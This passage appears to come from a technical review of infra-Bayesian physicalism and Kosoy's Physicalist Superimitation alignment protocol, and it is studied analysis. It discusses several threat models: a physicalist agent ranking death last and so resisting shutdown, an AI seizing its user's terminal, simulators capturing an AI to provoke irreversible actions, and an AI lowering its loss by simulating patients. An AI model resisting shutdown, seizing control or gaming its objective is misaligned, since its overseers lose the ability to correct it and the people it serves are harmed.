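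A second set, $\Phi$, contains the possible histories of the physical universe. Each hypothesis may use its own $\Phi$, so one hypothesis can describe the world in terms of patients and nurses and another in terms of atoms. The hypothesis, $\Theta$, is a joint belief about $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$. The two are usually connected. For example, the number a calculator displays depends on the correct answer to the sum someone typed in.

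$\Theta$ is a closed convex set of contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than one. If it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. The missing probability counts as a loss of zero. A contribution with a total of 0.8 has the same effect as an evaluator with a scale of 0.8 and an offset of 0.2 in the agent that Aryal and colleagues built.

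### The bridge transform

The theory needs a criterion for when a universe runs a program. Kosoy told Filan that a universe runs a program when the physical world would look different if the program had a different output.

To express this, the theory adds the set $\alpha\subseteq\Gamma$ of all computational universes consistent with a given physical history. The universe has run a program if every member of $\alpha$ gives it the same output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which restates and revises the theory, uses the example of 7 × 9. If one member of $\alpha$ gives 16 and another gives 42, then nobody has ever worked out the product or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

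The bridge transform turns a belief about $\Gamma\times\Phi$ into a belief that also covers $\alpha$. A contribution $\theta$ over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if $y\in\alpha$ in every triple to which it gives weight, and if

$$\mathrm{pr}\Big[\chi\cdot(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\Big]\in\Theta\qquad\text{for every map } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma.$$

Here $s$ replaces the computational universe $y$ with $s(y)$ and leaves $\alpha$ and the physical state $x$ unchanged. The factor $\chi$ deletes every triple in which $s(y)$ lies outside $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$ from what remains. In words, any change to the programs' outputs that the physical facts permit must still give something that the hypothesis allows.

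The smallest example has one physical bit and one program that outputs 0 or 1. In the copying universe, the bit always equals the program's output, while in the ignoring universe it is always 0. The agent knows nothing about the output in either universe. When the bit is 0, there are four possibilities to check.

| Possibility | $\alpha$ | Copying universe | Ignoring universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is 0 and the program runs | {0} | Allowed | Allowed |
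| The output is 0 and the program does not run | {0, 1} | Excluded | Allowed |
| The output is 1 and the program runs | {1} | Excluded | Allowed |
| The output is 1 and the program does not run | {0, 1} | Excluded | Allowed |

When $s$ changes every output to 1, the new output in the second row is still in $\alpha$, so the triple is kept, but it now combines an output of 1 with a bit of 0. The copying hypothesis rules out that combination, so the transform excludes the row. In the first row, the same change gives an output that is not in $\alpha$, so the factor $\chi$ deletes the triple and nothing is left that could violate the hypothesis. The copying universe therefore definitely runs the program. In the ignoring universe, every combination of an output with a bit of 0 is allowed, so the program may or may not run.

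Between these extremes, the transform gives a maximum probability that the program does not run. Kosoy and Appel prove that this maximum is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions of the physical state. For example, if the bit matches the output 90% of the time, the device can be described as copying the output in 80% of cases and tossing a fair coin in the other 20%. The distance is then 0.8, so the probability that the program does not run is at most 0.2.

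### Why one probability distribution is not enough

The construction fails if the agent holds a single distribution over the outputs. Suppose it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each in the ignoring universe, and consider the possibility that the program does not run in 10% of cases, split evenly between the two outputs. Let $s$ change every output to 1. The cases in which the program doesn't run all remain and now have an output of 1. Together with the 45% in which the program runs and outputs 1, they make 55%, but the hypothesis allows only 50%, so the transform excludes the possibility. The same happens for any percentage above zero, so the transform implies that the universe runs a program on which nothing in it depends.

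The ignoring universe in the table gives a sensible result because a credal set that allows every probability of a 1 also allows 55%. Asking whether the universe runs a program makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about the program in a way that no single probability can express. Kosoy illustrates this with 2 + 2, where anyone already certain of the answer will always conclude that the universe computes it.

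The agent's own choices raise a similar problem. To evaluate an action, the agent keeps only the part of its belief in which it takes that action. If it had given the action a probability of 1%, the total probability in that part would be at most 0.01. Missing probability counts as zero loss, so any action the agent thought unlikely would appear to have low loss. A physicalist agent's hypotheses therefore place no constraints on its own behaviour.

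### How the agent finds itself and chooses

The agent needs no bridge rules because it has access to its own source code and can check whether the universe runs it. The code is a program that turns a history of actions and observations into the next action, and the agent can obtain it by quining, a standard technique that lets a program obtain its own text. Suppose the input is a red room, and the possible outputs are to raise the left or the right hand. If the physical universe would differ depending on the output, the universe runs the agent on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

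It matters whether this happens, but not how often. Kosoy argued to Filan that the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers in separate rooms running the same AI look like two copies, but it is much less clear how many copies are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires.

The agent then evaluates a policy $\pi$ by its worst expected loss:

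$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi,\zeta)=\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{y,\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha).$$

The agent transforms each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states and mixes the results using the weights that the prior $\zeta$ gives the hypotheses. The maximum runs over the contributions in this mixture under which the agent's source code behaves as $\pi$ prescribes. The loss $L$ depends only on what programs output and which of them run. A hypothesis under which the agent never exists has the same loss for every policy, so it does not affect the choice of policy.

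The condition that the code behaves as $\pi$ prescribes applies only to histories that the agent actually lives through. Otherwise, someone could simulate the agent waking up with false memories, and the agent would have to treat the simulation's behaviour as its own choice. It then could not trust its memory, so it could not learn anything. For the same reason, the condition does not apply if the computer on which the agent runs its experiments returns wrong answers.

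For example, suppose the agent can press a button that makes the universe run a program $P$, which simulates someone enjoying a meal. The loss is 0 if $P$ runs and 1 if it does not. If the agent presses the button, $P$ certainly runs and the loss is 0. If it doesn't, $P$ may not run, and the worst-case loss is 1. The agent therefore presses the button to minimize its worst-case loss.

The agent never updates its beliefs. It chooses a policy for all possible histories in advance, and observations matter only because the policy can respond to them. This is simple to define but impractical to carry out, because the number of policies grows so quickly. With two possible actions and two possible observations in each of ten rounds, there are about $10^{308}$ deterministic policies that map observation histories to actions. Aryal and colleagues' agent has an update rule, but their model keeps the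 boundary between agent and environment. Kosoy and Appel give no general update rule for physicalist agents.

### The monotonicity principle

Suppose that $P$ simulates someone in pain, so the loss is 1 if it runs and 0 if it does not. Pressing the button makes the loss 1. If the agent doesn't press it, the transform still allows for the possibility that $P$ runs, as it did for the program in the ignoring universe. The worst-case loss is therefore also 1, so the agent has no reason to avoid pressing the button.

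This is the monotonicity principle: a physicalist agent in the original theory can never prefer that fewer programs run. Nobody has to impose the rule on the loss function. Kosoy and Appel show that an agent with any loss $L$ behaves exactly as if its loss were

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\;y\in\alpha'}L(y,\alpha').$$

A smaller $\alpha'$ means that the universe determines more facts about programs. The formula therefore replaces the loss in each situation with the highest loss that could result if more programs were running. For the painful simulation, this highest loss is 1 in every situation.

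The principle comes from wanting to treat every description of the universe as provisional. A hypothesis about atoms may later be replaced by one about smaller things, and those may run programs that the atoms do not. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a layer beneath the quantum fields that encodes suffering people. No description can establish that a program is not running, because a more detailed one could show that it is.

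The consequences are hard to accept. For a fixed $y$, the worst possible outcome is the destruction of everything. Adding a new world with no connection to ours can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. If an agent cares only about its own experiences, death is its worst outcome, though most people can imagine lives that would be worse than not living. Kosoy and Appel note that ranking death last makes it harder to get such an agent to accept a shutdown.

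Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. The theory may contain a mistake. An agent may never be sure that death is the end, in which case it can rank death above the worst thing it can imagine. They also considered simply accepting the principle, which they thought might do little damage in practice. An AI that learned a user's loss and applied the monotone version would choose wrongly between destruction and something worse, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone terribly wrong. A more worrying case involves several users. The AI might create a separate world to suit each of them, and Alice's world could contain things that Bob considers atrocities. The monotone version of Bob's loss would not penalize them.

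*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* traces the problem beyond the bridge transform to the worst-case rule itself. It assumes, as Kosoy does, that an exact repetition of an experience matters less morally than the first occurrence, or not at all. Suppose repetition doesn't matter at all, and an agent knows nothing about a distant galaxy. In the worst case, every kind of torture the agent could prevent here is already happening there, so preventing it here achieves nothing, while no good experience is happening there, so creating one here counts in full. The agent would then behave as the monotonicity principle requires even if its theory of programs were perfect. Avoiding this would require laws that limit what may be happening in places the agent will never see.

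### The repair and its price

In 2024 Kosoy proposed a way to remove the principle. The 2025 article develops the proposal with proofs and calls the new construction the conservative bridge transform. It keeps only those members of the original transform in which as few programs run as possible, then adds whatever is needed to make the result a consistent hypothesis. To be consistent, a hypothesis can specify a program's output with confidence only if the program runs. Under the conservative transform, the program doesn't run in the ignoring universe. An agent that uses this transform will leave the button alone if $P$ simulates pain.

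With this change, an agent can also care about what happens inside its own computations. For example, it might avoid simulating a suffering person in detail and use a rougher prediction instead. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* warns that an agent too reluctant to run simulations may be unable to learn, and suggests letting it run them freely on one trusted computer.

The article proves that the new transform always produces a consistent hypothesis and can produce every consistent hypothesis. Intersections and weighted mixtures of such hypotheses are also consistent. Another result concerns programs that depend on each other. If a universe runs a treatment planner only when a diagnostic program with two possible outputs returns 1, it must also run the diagnostic program. The article treats these sensible properties as only weak evidence that the definition is right.

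The repair loses a useful property of the original transform, that learning more never adds a possibility the agent had ruled out. The article gives a counterexample with one program, which outputs 1 or 2, and a physical universe with a single state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program does not run, because nothing physical depends on it. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it must conclude that the program does run, which it had ruled out, because a hypothesis that fixes the output at 1 is consistent only if the program runs.

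Kosoy and Appel considered nearly the same repair in 2021 but set it aside because they expected it to damage an agent's ability to learn. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle expresses something true about learning, namely that an agent can find out that a program is running but can't become confident that it isn't. The conservative transform leaves what the agent can find out unchanged and adds the postulate that a program does not run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

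Another of Kosoy's proposals keeps the transform unchanged and describes one reference agent, such as a human user, in Cartesian terms. The loss can then depend in any way on that agent's actions and observations, without a monotonicity constraint. But the hypotheses again need bridge rules, this time for the reference agent.

### Proved and missing results

Most of the proved results concern the bridge transform.

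| Subject | Proved | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which programs run | The transform exists for every hypothesis over finite sets and changes continuously with it | A complete theory for infinitely many programs and states |
| More detailed descriptions | The original transform never withdraws the conclusion that a program runs | The conservative transform lacks a comparable guarantee |
| Agreement with the ordinary theory | Every policy has the same loss as in the Cartesian theory, if the law is causal and the agent's computer cannot simulate the agent on histories that never happen | An extension to environments that respond to predictions of the agent |
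| Values | Definitions of losses for selfish agents, hidden states and simple physical models | A definition for physical theories that involve chance |
| Hypotheses | Mixtures of hypotheses behave as they should | A natural simplicity prior |
| Learning | No regret bound | A settled definition of regret and a bound for some class of hypotheses |

An important check on the physicalist calculation is that it agrees with the ordinary theory when a world has a clean boundary between agent and environment. A regret bound for such a world would therefore carry over unchanged, but would add nothing about agents that are part of their world. The agreement fails in Newcomb-like problems. If a predictor simulates a selfish agent in a situation that never occurs, the agent counts the simulated loss as its own.

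Kosoy sketched to Filan a hypothesis for quantum mechanics that fixes the outcome probabilities for each measurement separately and leaves the correlations between incompatible measurements open. Gergely Szucs later developed this into an interpretation of quantum mechanics with worked examples. This work suggests that the framework can express real physics, but it is not evidence that an agent built on the framework would be safe.

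Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesian physicalism mainly to stop agents from treating their own observations as special, but it also allows for unobserved rewards, embedded agents and evidence from one's own existence. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that so many benefits would be unlikely if the theory were not close to some deeper truth. That is a fair reason to keep working on the theory, but several of the benefits come directly from the choice of definitions. For example, the loss can depend on unobserved events because Kosoy and Appel chose inputs that allow it. This does not show that an agent could learn enough to keep the loss low.

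### The missing regret bound

In 2022, Kosoy told Filan that the original article proved no bounds on loss. Kosoy expected that a very simple bound could be proved, in which an agent that can run an experiment that causes no loss and reveals which universe it is in should do as well as if it had known from the start. This strong assumption fails for the two environments with opposite first moves, where the agent can learn which environment it is in only by making the irreversible move.

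Kosoy then worked mainly on bandits for a year and reported little progress on physicalism's open problems. The 2025 article still describes the lack of a connection to learning theory as the biggest gap. It calls for a definition of physicalist regret and for bounds on it, because proving that an agent is safe would require both. Kosoy's notes on Formal Computational Realism propose a definition but do not prove that any algorithm satisfies it.

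The candidate divides the agent into three parts. A simulator runs any program on request. A learner experiments with the simulator for $\tau$ steps and then writes a program for a controller, which acts in the world. The learner never touches the world, so it can experiment as much as it likes. It learns about mathematics, such as how well a plan performs in a simulation, and keeps its prior beliefs about the physical universe. In simplified notation, a learner $\mu$ must satisfy

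$$\sum_{\tau<N}\ell_\tau(\mu)\;\le\;\sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_{\pi}\ell_\tau(\pi)+q_\tau\,\varepsilon(\Theta,N)\Big)$$

for every mathematical hypothesis $\Theta$ in its class. The loss $\ell_\tau(\mu)$ is what the agent can expect after $\tau$ steps of training, and the minimum is the lowest loss that any policy could achieve at that point. The factor $q_\tau$ is the greatest probability, under the agent's beliefs, that the agent exists, so regret has to be low even in worlds where it is unlikely to exist. The term $\varepsilon$ has to go to zero as $N$ grows.

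This would be a regret bound in computing time rather than in rounds of experience. Kosoy chose it because traps make it impossible in general to learn about the physical universe by trial and error. The candidate definition gets around this by requiring only that the agent come close to the best plan for its beliefs. If those beliefs give a real trap too little weight, that plan may lead into the trap.

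### The hospital's seven conditions

Without a regret bound, the hospital has no theorem to cite, but it can still ask which of the seven conditions would become easier to meet if someone proved such a bound.

The values condition could benefit most. The loss depends on which computations the universe runs, so an agent gains nothing by disturbing a blood pressure monitor if the patient is no healthier. All physicalist agents also define their losses over the same set, which makes it possible to state exactly what it means for an AI to share a user's values. Kosoy's proposed alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, relies on this. But the theory treats a perfect simulation of a thing as the thing itself. If the hospital's loss depends only on whether the universe computes the lives of healthy patients, an agent could achieve a low loss by simulating them. To prevent this, the loss would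 have to refer to the patients who are actually in the beds.

Physicalism also helps with the match condition, because a physicalist hypothesis can describe the agent's computer like any other object, including the unintended side effects that worried Byrnes. The guarantees would still assume that the agent's memory is intact and its computer works. Kosoy's candidate definition also deliberately ignores the side effects of running simulations during training. Kosoy considers this tolerable because the learner has no access to outside observations during training, so it is unlikely that anything in it could learn to attack other systems.

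Coverage might be easier in principle, since a hypothesis can leave parts of physics unspecified and doesn't have to predict the agent's own choices. But nobody has specified a class of physicalist hypotheses that is both realistic and learnable, so a hospital could not yet say which hypothesis it needs evidence for.

The benchmark condition depends on which transform the agent uses. Suppose the hospital wants to limit suffering, and its loss is 1 whenever the universe runs a computation of a patient in pain. Under the original transform, no policy can guarantee a loss below 1, so every policy meets the benchmark. The conservative transform gives a useful benchmark, but only because it assumes that computations do not run without a reason. A safety case would need evidence for that assumption from outside the theory, for instance evidence that its description of the ward includes everything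 that can feel pain.

Under the candidate definition, the hospital relies on the agent's prior beliefs about which treatments could cause irreversible harm. The definition does not include an advisor who could correct those beliefs, though the framework does not rule one out.

Whether the rate condition is met is not yet known, because the function $\varepsilon$ has not been specified. Kosoy expects $\varepsilon$ to depend on how complicated the hypothesis is and on how long the computations that would test it take to run.

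The definitions also seem to require a very large amount of computation. For 20 programs with one-bit outputs, the number of possible sets $\alpha$ has more than 315,000 digits. Special structure might make the calculation much shorter, as it does for a ward of patients who do not affect each other, but Kosoy and Appel left open the computational complexity of the bridge transform.

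## Physicalist Superimitation: the protocol that would use the theory

Kosoy hopes to use infra-Bayesian physicalism to build an AI that works out what its user wants and then pursues it far more effectively than the user could. Kosoy called this proposal Physicalist Superimitation in 2023, and it is now called Computational Superimitation. Most research on inferring goals from behaviour is less ambitious and aims for an AI that does as well as the person it learns from, or better only because it makes fewer random errors.

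In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy claims that the protocol has a combination of advantages that no rival approach offers. It comes with an argument that harmful hypotheses would not take control of the AI, and it does not limit the AI's knowledge, its methods or the size of its effects on the world. Without those limits, little would restrain the AI if it inferred the wrong goals.

### From hypotheses to a policy

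Suppose a doctor sits alone in a room with a terminal. The AI writes on the screen and watches the doctor through a camera. It starts with a prior over physicalist hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it uses the bridge transform to find the programs that the universe runs, then works out which of them are agents. These may include the doctor, other people, animals, other AIs and people who died long ago. The AI picks out the user from among these agents and infers the user's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. It discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one.

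Finally, the AI chooses one policy for all the remaining hypotheses. In simplified notation, it maximises

$$\sum_{\Theta}\zeta(\Theta)\,\mathbb E_{\Theta,\pi}[U_\Theta],$$

where $\zeta(\Theta)$ is the prior weight of a hypothesis and $U_\Theta$ is the utility function of the user in that hypothesis. This describes only what the AI should optimise. Kosoy hopes that a practical algorithm can approximate it without going through every hypothesis, but nobody knows such an algorithm yet.

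Finding the user as a program inside the universe addresses several problems. The program determines what the doctor would do even in situations that never occur, which observing the doctor can't show. The designers don't have to decide whether the doctor's outputs are muscle movements or nerve signals. They also avoid the risk that the AI learns to serve the sensors attached to the doctor instead of the doctor.

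Kosoy proposes to identify the user, here the doctor, by cause and effect. In physicalism, one program affects another if the first program's output changes whether the second runs or what input it receives. The doctor can see everything the AI writes, and the AI can see much of what the doctor does, so each quickly affects the other. No other agent is so closely connected to the AI early in the AI's existence. The AI serves the doctor's goals as they were before it began to influence the doctor, so it gains nothing by changing what the doctor wants.

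*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, an essay that criticises attempts to define alignment mathematically, points out that an AI built to obey whoever controls a terminal might seize the terminal and then obey itself. Kosoy's rule about the past should prevent this, because a later seizure doesn't change who the user was at the start. But the rule works only if the AI identified the right agent. Kosoy warns that the designers must set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure nobody else is in the room. If the threshold were so low that a fly also counted as a user, the AI would discard the true description of the room and plan for false ones.

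### Bargaining between possible users

The simple version has to add up utilities from different hypotheses, although utility functions have no natural common scale. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the doctor mainly wants fast recoveries and a 40% chance that the doctor mainly wants few side effects. Treatment A has a utility of 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, while treatment B has 6 and 8. The AI prefers B, by 6.8 to 6. If it measured the second utility function in units twice as large, B's 8 would become 4, and the AI would prefer A, by 6 to 5.2.

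An optional extra step replaces the sum with Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing gains. The AI also infers each possible user's prior beliefs and then chooses the policy that maximises

$$\prod_i\big(\mathbb E_i[U_i\mid\pi]-d_i\big),$$

where $\mathbb E_i$ uses the beliefs of possible user $i$, and $d_i$ is what that user would expect from the policy chosen by the simple version. If one policy improves matters by 5 for one possible user and 0.5 for another, and a second policy improves them by 2 for each, the AI picks the second, because 4 is greater than 2.5. Changing the units no longer affects this comparison, though it can still affect the policy from which the bargaining starts.

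Kosoy includes this step because it allows trade between agents who never meet. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, two agents live in different universes. One likes apples but lives where they grow badly, and the other likes bananas. If each can reason about the other, each could grow the fruit the other prefers. The possible users in the protocol could make similar deals, even though at most one of them is real.

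### Measuring agency

To find the agents among all the programs, the AI needs a definition of an agent. Kosoy's candidate is the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$. The agency of a policy $\pi$ is

$$g(\pi)=\max_{U,N}\Big(\min_{\pi'}\big\{K(\pi'):\ \mathbb E_{\zeta_N,\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb E_{\zeta_N,\pi}[U]\big\}-K(U,N)\Big).$$

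Here $U$ is a possible goal and $N$ is a programming language. The language determines which worlds are simple to describe, and therefore the prior $\zeta_N$. The first term is the length of the shortest policy that serves the goal at least as well as $\pi$ does under that prior. The second is the description length of the goal and the language. A policy has high agency if, for some goal and language with a short description, no short policy would serve the goal as well under the resulting prior.

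For example, suppose the shortest description of a chess program is 10,000 bits long. Describing the goal of winning at chess, together with a suitable prior, takes 500 bits, and no program shorter than 8,000 bits plays as well. The program's agency is then at least 7,500 bits. Interpreting its goal as making exactly the moves it makes would score about zero, because describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the program. A rock has almost no agency because "do nothing" is a very short policy.

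A policy's agency is at most the length of its description, up to a constant. Kosoy therefore interprets the measure as roughly the number of bits in a policy that contribute to its agency. For any given level of agency, some computable policy exceeds it, and Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has infinite agency. The choice of description language changes the measure by at most a constant.

Something can need a long description without being an agent. A sequence of 10,000 coin flips almost always needs about 10,000 bits to describe, but Kosoy conjectures that random flips rarely produce much agency. If the conjecture is false, the AI might mistake complicated noise for agents.

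Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every object. Kosoy expects to replace these description lengths with ones based on a frugal universal prior, which is still undefined. A physicalist version of the measure also uses the agent's source code to locate the agent in the universe.

### What behaviour reveals about goals

The same calculation can suggest what an agent wants. If the agent's prior is known, the best candidates are the utility functions that give the highest or nearly the highest agency. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals, partly because any behaviour is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy answers with the penalty for long descriptions, which removes most of the credit for such a goal.

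Even so, several simple goals may fit equally well. Kosoy conjectured that this problem largely disappears for a perfect agent. Under the conjecture, if the same policy is optimal for two computable utility functions with the same prior, then near each possible history the functions differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now includes a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true.

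A simple example shows how it can fail. Two users choose between 0 and 1 in every round, and both prefer 1. The first values each round 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the second 0.5 times as much. Both always choose 1, so they behave identically. The AI then finds a way to give up one unit now and gain one in each of the next two rounds. The gain is worth 1.71 units now to the first user and 0.75 to the second, so the AI should accept the trade for the first user and refuse it for the second. But it cannot tell from their past choices which user it is serving.

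Superimitation will often meet this problem, because the AI's value comes from having options that the user lacks. A related difficulty is that the AI can probably infer the user's goals exactly only in the limit as the user's agency approaches infinity, where the user already acts perfectly and needs no help. With a real user, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more skilfully.

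Kosoy considers several ways to give the AI an advantage over its user. Extra sensors and actions would help but would not make the AI better at thinking. Kosoy prefers to give it faster hardware, or hardware that can run computations the user cannot run at all. The model of the user should then include conscious thought as well as visible behaviour. Kosoy speculates that a future version of ADAM could treat parts of a person's inner life as exchanges with an internal computer.

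*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* also objects that people are not perfectly rational, so no mathematical object of reasonable size describes them exactly. Kosoy replies that anyone who calls an AI good or safe already assumes that people have fairly well-defined values. Astronomers likewise talk about the sun's centre of mass, although it is unclear exactly which particles belong to the sun. If people turn out to consist of several competing agents, the theory may need to be extended, but Kosoy would start with the simplest model.

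This reply justifies using an approximation but doesn't show that the approximation is accurate enough. Reasonable definitions of the sun's centre of mass give nearly the same point. In the two-user example, however, the two descriptions of the users' goals agree on every past choice but lead to opposite advice about a new one.

### The user's goals and the user's beliefs

Under Kosoy's criterion, an AI is approximately aligned when it approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. The AI can start from those beliefs and gather more evidence, so the criterion still allows it to act on more accurate beliefs than the user's.

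Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has a 30% chance of a serious allergy to a drug. Giving the drug has a utility of 10 if the patient has no allergy and −40 otherwise, while doing nothing has a utility of 0. The expected utility of giving the drug is −5, so the doctor would not give it. An AI that can test perfectly for the allergy gives the drug only when it is safe, which has an expected utility of 7. Letting the AI decide is therefore better by the doctor's own beliefs.

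The criterion has two parts. Axiological alignment means that the AI has the user's goals, and is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment. Epistemic alignment means that the AI's beliefs match the user's. According to Kosoy, epistemic alignment implies inner alignment, which requires that the learning process not produce a harmful agent with goals of its own. In learning theory, such an agent would appear as a hypothesis. An AI with the right goals could still do great harm if it became convinced of a hypothesis that the user would reject.

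The criterion doesn't require the AI to accept correction. Once the AI is confident that it has identified the user and the user's goals, it will defer to the user only as far as those goals require. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* questions whether a general ability to accept correction would solve the problem. People want this ability in case the first version of an AI has errors, but those errors might remove the ability. Any such safeguard therefore has to assume that some part of the design is correct. That is a fair point, but it is easier to test whether an AI will stop when someone presses a switch than whether it has correctly inferred a person's goals.

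### Capture by simulators

The part of the criterion about beliefs responds to a threat that Christiano described. Intelligent beings in a hypothetical universe might try to influence ours by simulating the AI's surroundings, as in the earlier example of a manipulated Cartesian agent.

The simulators could make everything in the simulation look normal for years. As long as the simulation hypothesis and ordinary physics predict the same observations, no evidence can distinguish them, so if the simulation hypothesis starts with more weight because it is shorter, it keeps that advantage. When the AI faces an important decision, the simulation hypothesis predicts a large benefit from whatever action the simulators want it to take in our world.

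If the AI could recover from the mistake, the false prediction would discredit the hypothesis, and the AI would do better afterwards. But one irreversible action might be all the simulators need. An ordinary regret bound that assumes there are no traps doesn't protect against such an action.

According to Kosoy, the danger depends on how much the AI knows about which universes are likely to contain intelligent life and what that life would want. Designers could in principle use this knowledge to build a prior that excludes simulation hypotheses, but this might be very difficult. An earlier version of the protocol, PreDCA, instead looked for agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. If some of them were clearly not humans, animals or earlier AIs, the AI would discard the hypothesis. This required a reliable way to classify the agents, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for one.

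### The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture

Kosoy then found an argument that might make the filter unnecessary. It depends on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, an informal claim that two physicalist agents in the same universe will converge to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

Cartesian agents can fail to converge on the same beliefs because each one's hypotheses concern its own observations. Suppose Alice has much more influence than Bob. Simulators then have more reason to imitate her experiences than his, so she gives more weight to being in a simulation. Even if both come to believe they are in a simulation, Alice will tend to believe the simulators are interested in her, while Bob will tend to believe they are interested in him.

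Physicalist agents don't have this problem if they watch each other closely. To simulate what Alice sees, the simulators must also simulate Bob. Bob expects to have the experiences of any program that is Bob, wherever it runs, so he too might be in this simulation. Alice and Bob should therefore give similar weight to the possibility that they are in it, even though the simulators built it only for Alice.

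In the protocol, Alice is the AI and Bob is the user. If the AI comes to believe a simulation hypothesis, the user would have come to believe it too given the same evidence. The hypothesis would also contain the user, so the AI would still serve the right person.

One objection is that the simulators might need only a rough copy of the user to fool the AI. The user would not recognise the copy as a version of themselves, so the two would no longer agree. Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a rough copy may not work, because the AI must not be able to tell it from a real person. If rough copies are a risk, the agent detector could accept them as users too.

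Accepting rough copies of the user would keep the AI focused on something like the user, but the simulators could choose what those copies want. A reader raised a similar concern about hypotheses whose small errors in describing the user change the AI's actions. Kosoy hopes a future theorem will rule out such hypotheses completely.

The conjecture also needs a more precise statement. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no general update rule, so it does not define what an agent believes after seeing evidence. Kosoy suggests defining agreement through behaviour instead. But behaviour also depends on goals, and Kosoy acknowledges that the theorem might have to assume the two agents have similar goals. The argument could then be circular, because the AI would need the user's goals before the theorem could show that it acquires them.

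Differences between the two priors also matter. Enough evidence will eventually correct the AI's mistakes if all of them are recoverable, but where traps exist, the AI may act irreversibly before that happens. Kosoy hopes the remaining difference would not be critical, and suggests that the protocol may need to make more use of the user's inferred prior.

### Whether people are physicalists

The agreement argument applies only if the user is a physicalist agent, and Kosoy doesn't know whether people are. If they are, the AI and its model of the user can both use physicalism. The original theory then required people's considered values to obey the monotonicity principle, but the conservative bridge transform removes that constraint.

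If people are closer to Cartesian agents, the AI could use Kosoy's proposal to describe the user in Cartesian terms, which brings back bridge rules.

A third possibility is to infer Cartesian goals and translate them into the original physicalist theory. The AI would then ignore any wish that certain computations, such as a detailed simulation of someone in pain, not be run. Kosoy thinks this might do little damage because the AI has no strong reason to run such computations. That reason would need checking for an AI that plans by simulating people.

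### The status of each step

A safety argument based on the protocol would need at least the following steps.

1. Under each hypothesis, the AI can determine which programs the universe runs. **Proved** for finite sets of programs and physical states, in the sense that the bridge transform always exists.
2. The AI can tell which of these programs are agents. **Informal**. ADAM has a definition, but Kosoy has not fixed a threshold or shown that the measure recognises people.
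3. The AI can identify the user by their close causal connection. **Informal**.
4. The user's program reveals their goals accurately enough for the AI to improve on their choices. **Conjectured**. The first conjecture about unique goals was false, and it covered only perfect agents.
5. The AI can represent those goals correctly in its own theory. **Informal**, because Kosoy has not settled whether to model people as physicalists.
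6. The AI's beliefs agree with those the user would reach from the same evidence. **Conjectured**, with some terms still undefined.
7. A practical algorithm comes close to the best policy for the specification and avoids irreversible harm while it learns. **Undefined**. Physicalist regret has only a candidate definition, and no one has proposed an algorithm.
8. An AI that meets all these requirements satisfies the alignment criterion. **Informal**.
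9. The finished machine runs the algorithm and has no dangerous effects outside the model. **Undefined** until there is an algorithm to check.

A regret bound would support the seventh step, and the sixth relies on similar guarantees. A reader asked Kosoy whether a harmful agent could arise outside any single hypothesis, in the shortcuts an AI uses to update its hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the AI would run an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. Without that result, the agreement argument would not cover harmful agents that arise in the learning process.

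Kosoy expects the protocol to develop in four stages. The first is an informal model, which uses mathematical ideas but isn't fully rigorous. The second is a toy model, which is rigorous but makes unrealistic assumptions that researchers then relax, such as unlimited computing time. The third is a semi-realistic model, which could in principle work under ideal conditions, for example if everyone else stopped developing more capable AI and its builders had a century to get it running. The last is a real implementation, with either formally verified code or a convincing argument that the differences between the implementation and the model don't matter. In 2023, Kosoy placed the work at the first stage and gave priority to the underlying theory of agents.

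The protocol as a whole still appears to be at that stage. Between the 2023 overview and mid-2025, Kosoy published posts on topics including bandits, regret bounds and prediction, but announced no formal version of the protocol in them. In the funding request to hire a third researcher, Kosoy calls it "one candidate approach" and lists other topics as CORAL's main focus. The clearest formal progress on any step is the conservative bridge transform, which removes one obstacle to the fifth step.

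*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* warns that very few people understand the protocol's assumptions well enough to question them, and expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel will not decide on their own that the specification is right and build a superintelligence from it. Kosoy replied that CORAL welcomes thoughtful criticism and would support a global moratorium that covered its own work. Kosoy hopes eventually to build a superintelligence on some version of the protocol, but only once the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have extensive support from mathematics, other sciences and experiments on smaller models. Kosoy would not wait for a worldwide academic consensus, but would go ahead only if other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. The decision could therefore come when there was no time left for further checks.

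## Whether the bounds can reach networks trained by gradient descent

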